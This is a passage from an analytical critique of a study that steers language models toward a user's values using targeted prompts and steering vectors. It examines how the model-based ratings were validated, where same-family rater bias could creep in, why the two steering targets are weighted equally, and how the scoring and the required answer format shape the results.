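Earlier work gives mixed support for using a GPT model as a rater. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 people rate the values in social media posts. The average rank correlation was 0.201 between two people and 0.165 between a person and GPT-4o without extra training. Fine-tuning on posts where people largely agreed raised the model's correlation to 0.294. GPT-4o mini had a higher correlation with individual people, 0.48, on the advice answers in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, but that figure comes from a different kind of text and a different calculation.

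Epstein and colleagues also found that for eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Ana might therefore disagree with a general rater about whether an answer reflects her values.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the answers to the dilemmas, the targeted prompt again beat the full profile, by 0.354 to 0.214. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say this avoids bias from using models of the same family, but GPT models still wrote the dilemmas and rated the answers. Having a Gemini model rate the existing Llama answers would be a better test of that bias.

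### What two equal targets leave out

Ana's products were 1.2 for self-directed action and 0.6 for dependability, but the program adds both vectors at the same strength. A user with products of 0.7 and 0.6 would get the same vectors. A question with five relevant values has ten possible pairs, so the 152 users share at most ten vector settings for it. The targeted prompt allows somewhat more variety because it also lists the less important values.

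Poole and Jahanbakhsh limited the targets to two because adding more vectors weakened each one and risked incoherent text. They also expected steering toward each target to strengthen the neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle. *Steering Geometry* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, since models trained to follow instructions, like the ones used here, reflected the circle less clearly in their activations. A prompt can give targets different weights. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) asks ten models to express values at four levels, from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects", which would at least let a user rank one target above another.

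The scoring doesn't quite match the way targets are selected either. Relevance helps decide the targets, but the rank correlation treats all relevant values alike. An answer to Ana that emphasised its two targets equally and gave the other three relevant values the same low emphasis would follow its instructions perfectly. Yet its rank correlation would be only 0.58, because Ana's own scores put achievement above dependability. With self-directed action and achievement as targets, the same kind of answer would reach 0.87. Some of the apparent failure to steer may therefore come from the choice of targets.

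The shared instructions also restrict the answers by requiring the model to recommend one side in two to four sentences, without simply advising a balance. Someone like Ana, who cares about both her project and her neighbours, might prefer a shorter residency with a plan for the medicine deliveries. The prompt discourages that kind of compromise, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the methods can steer the model to the middle of the range.
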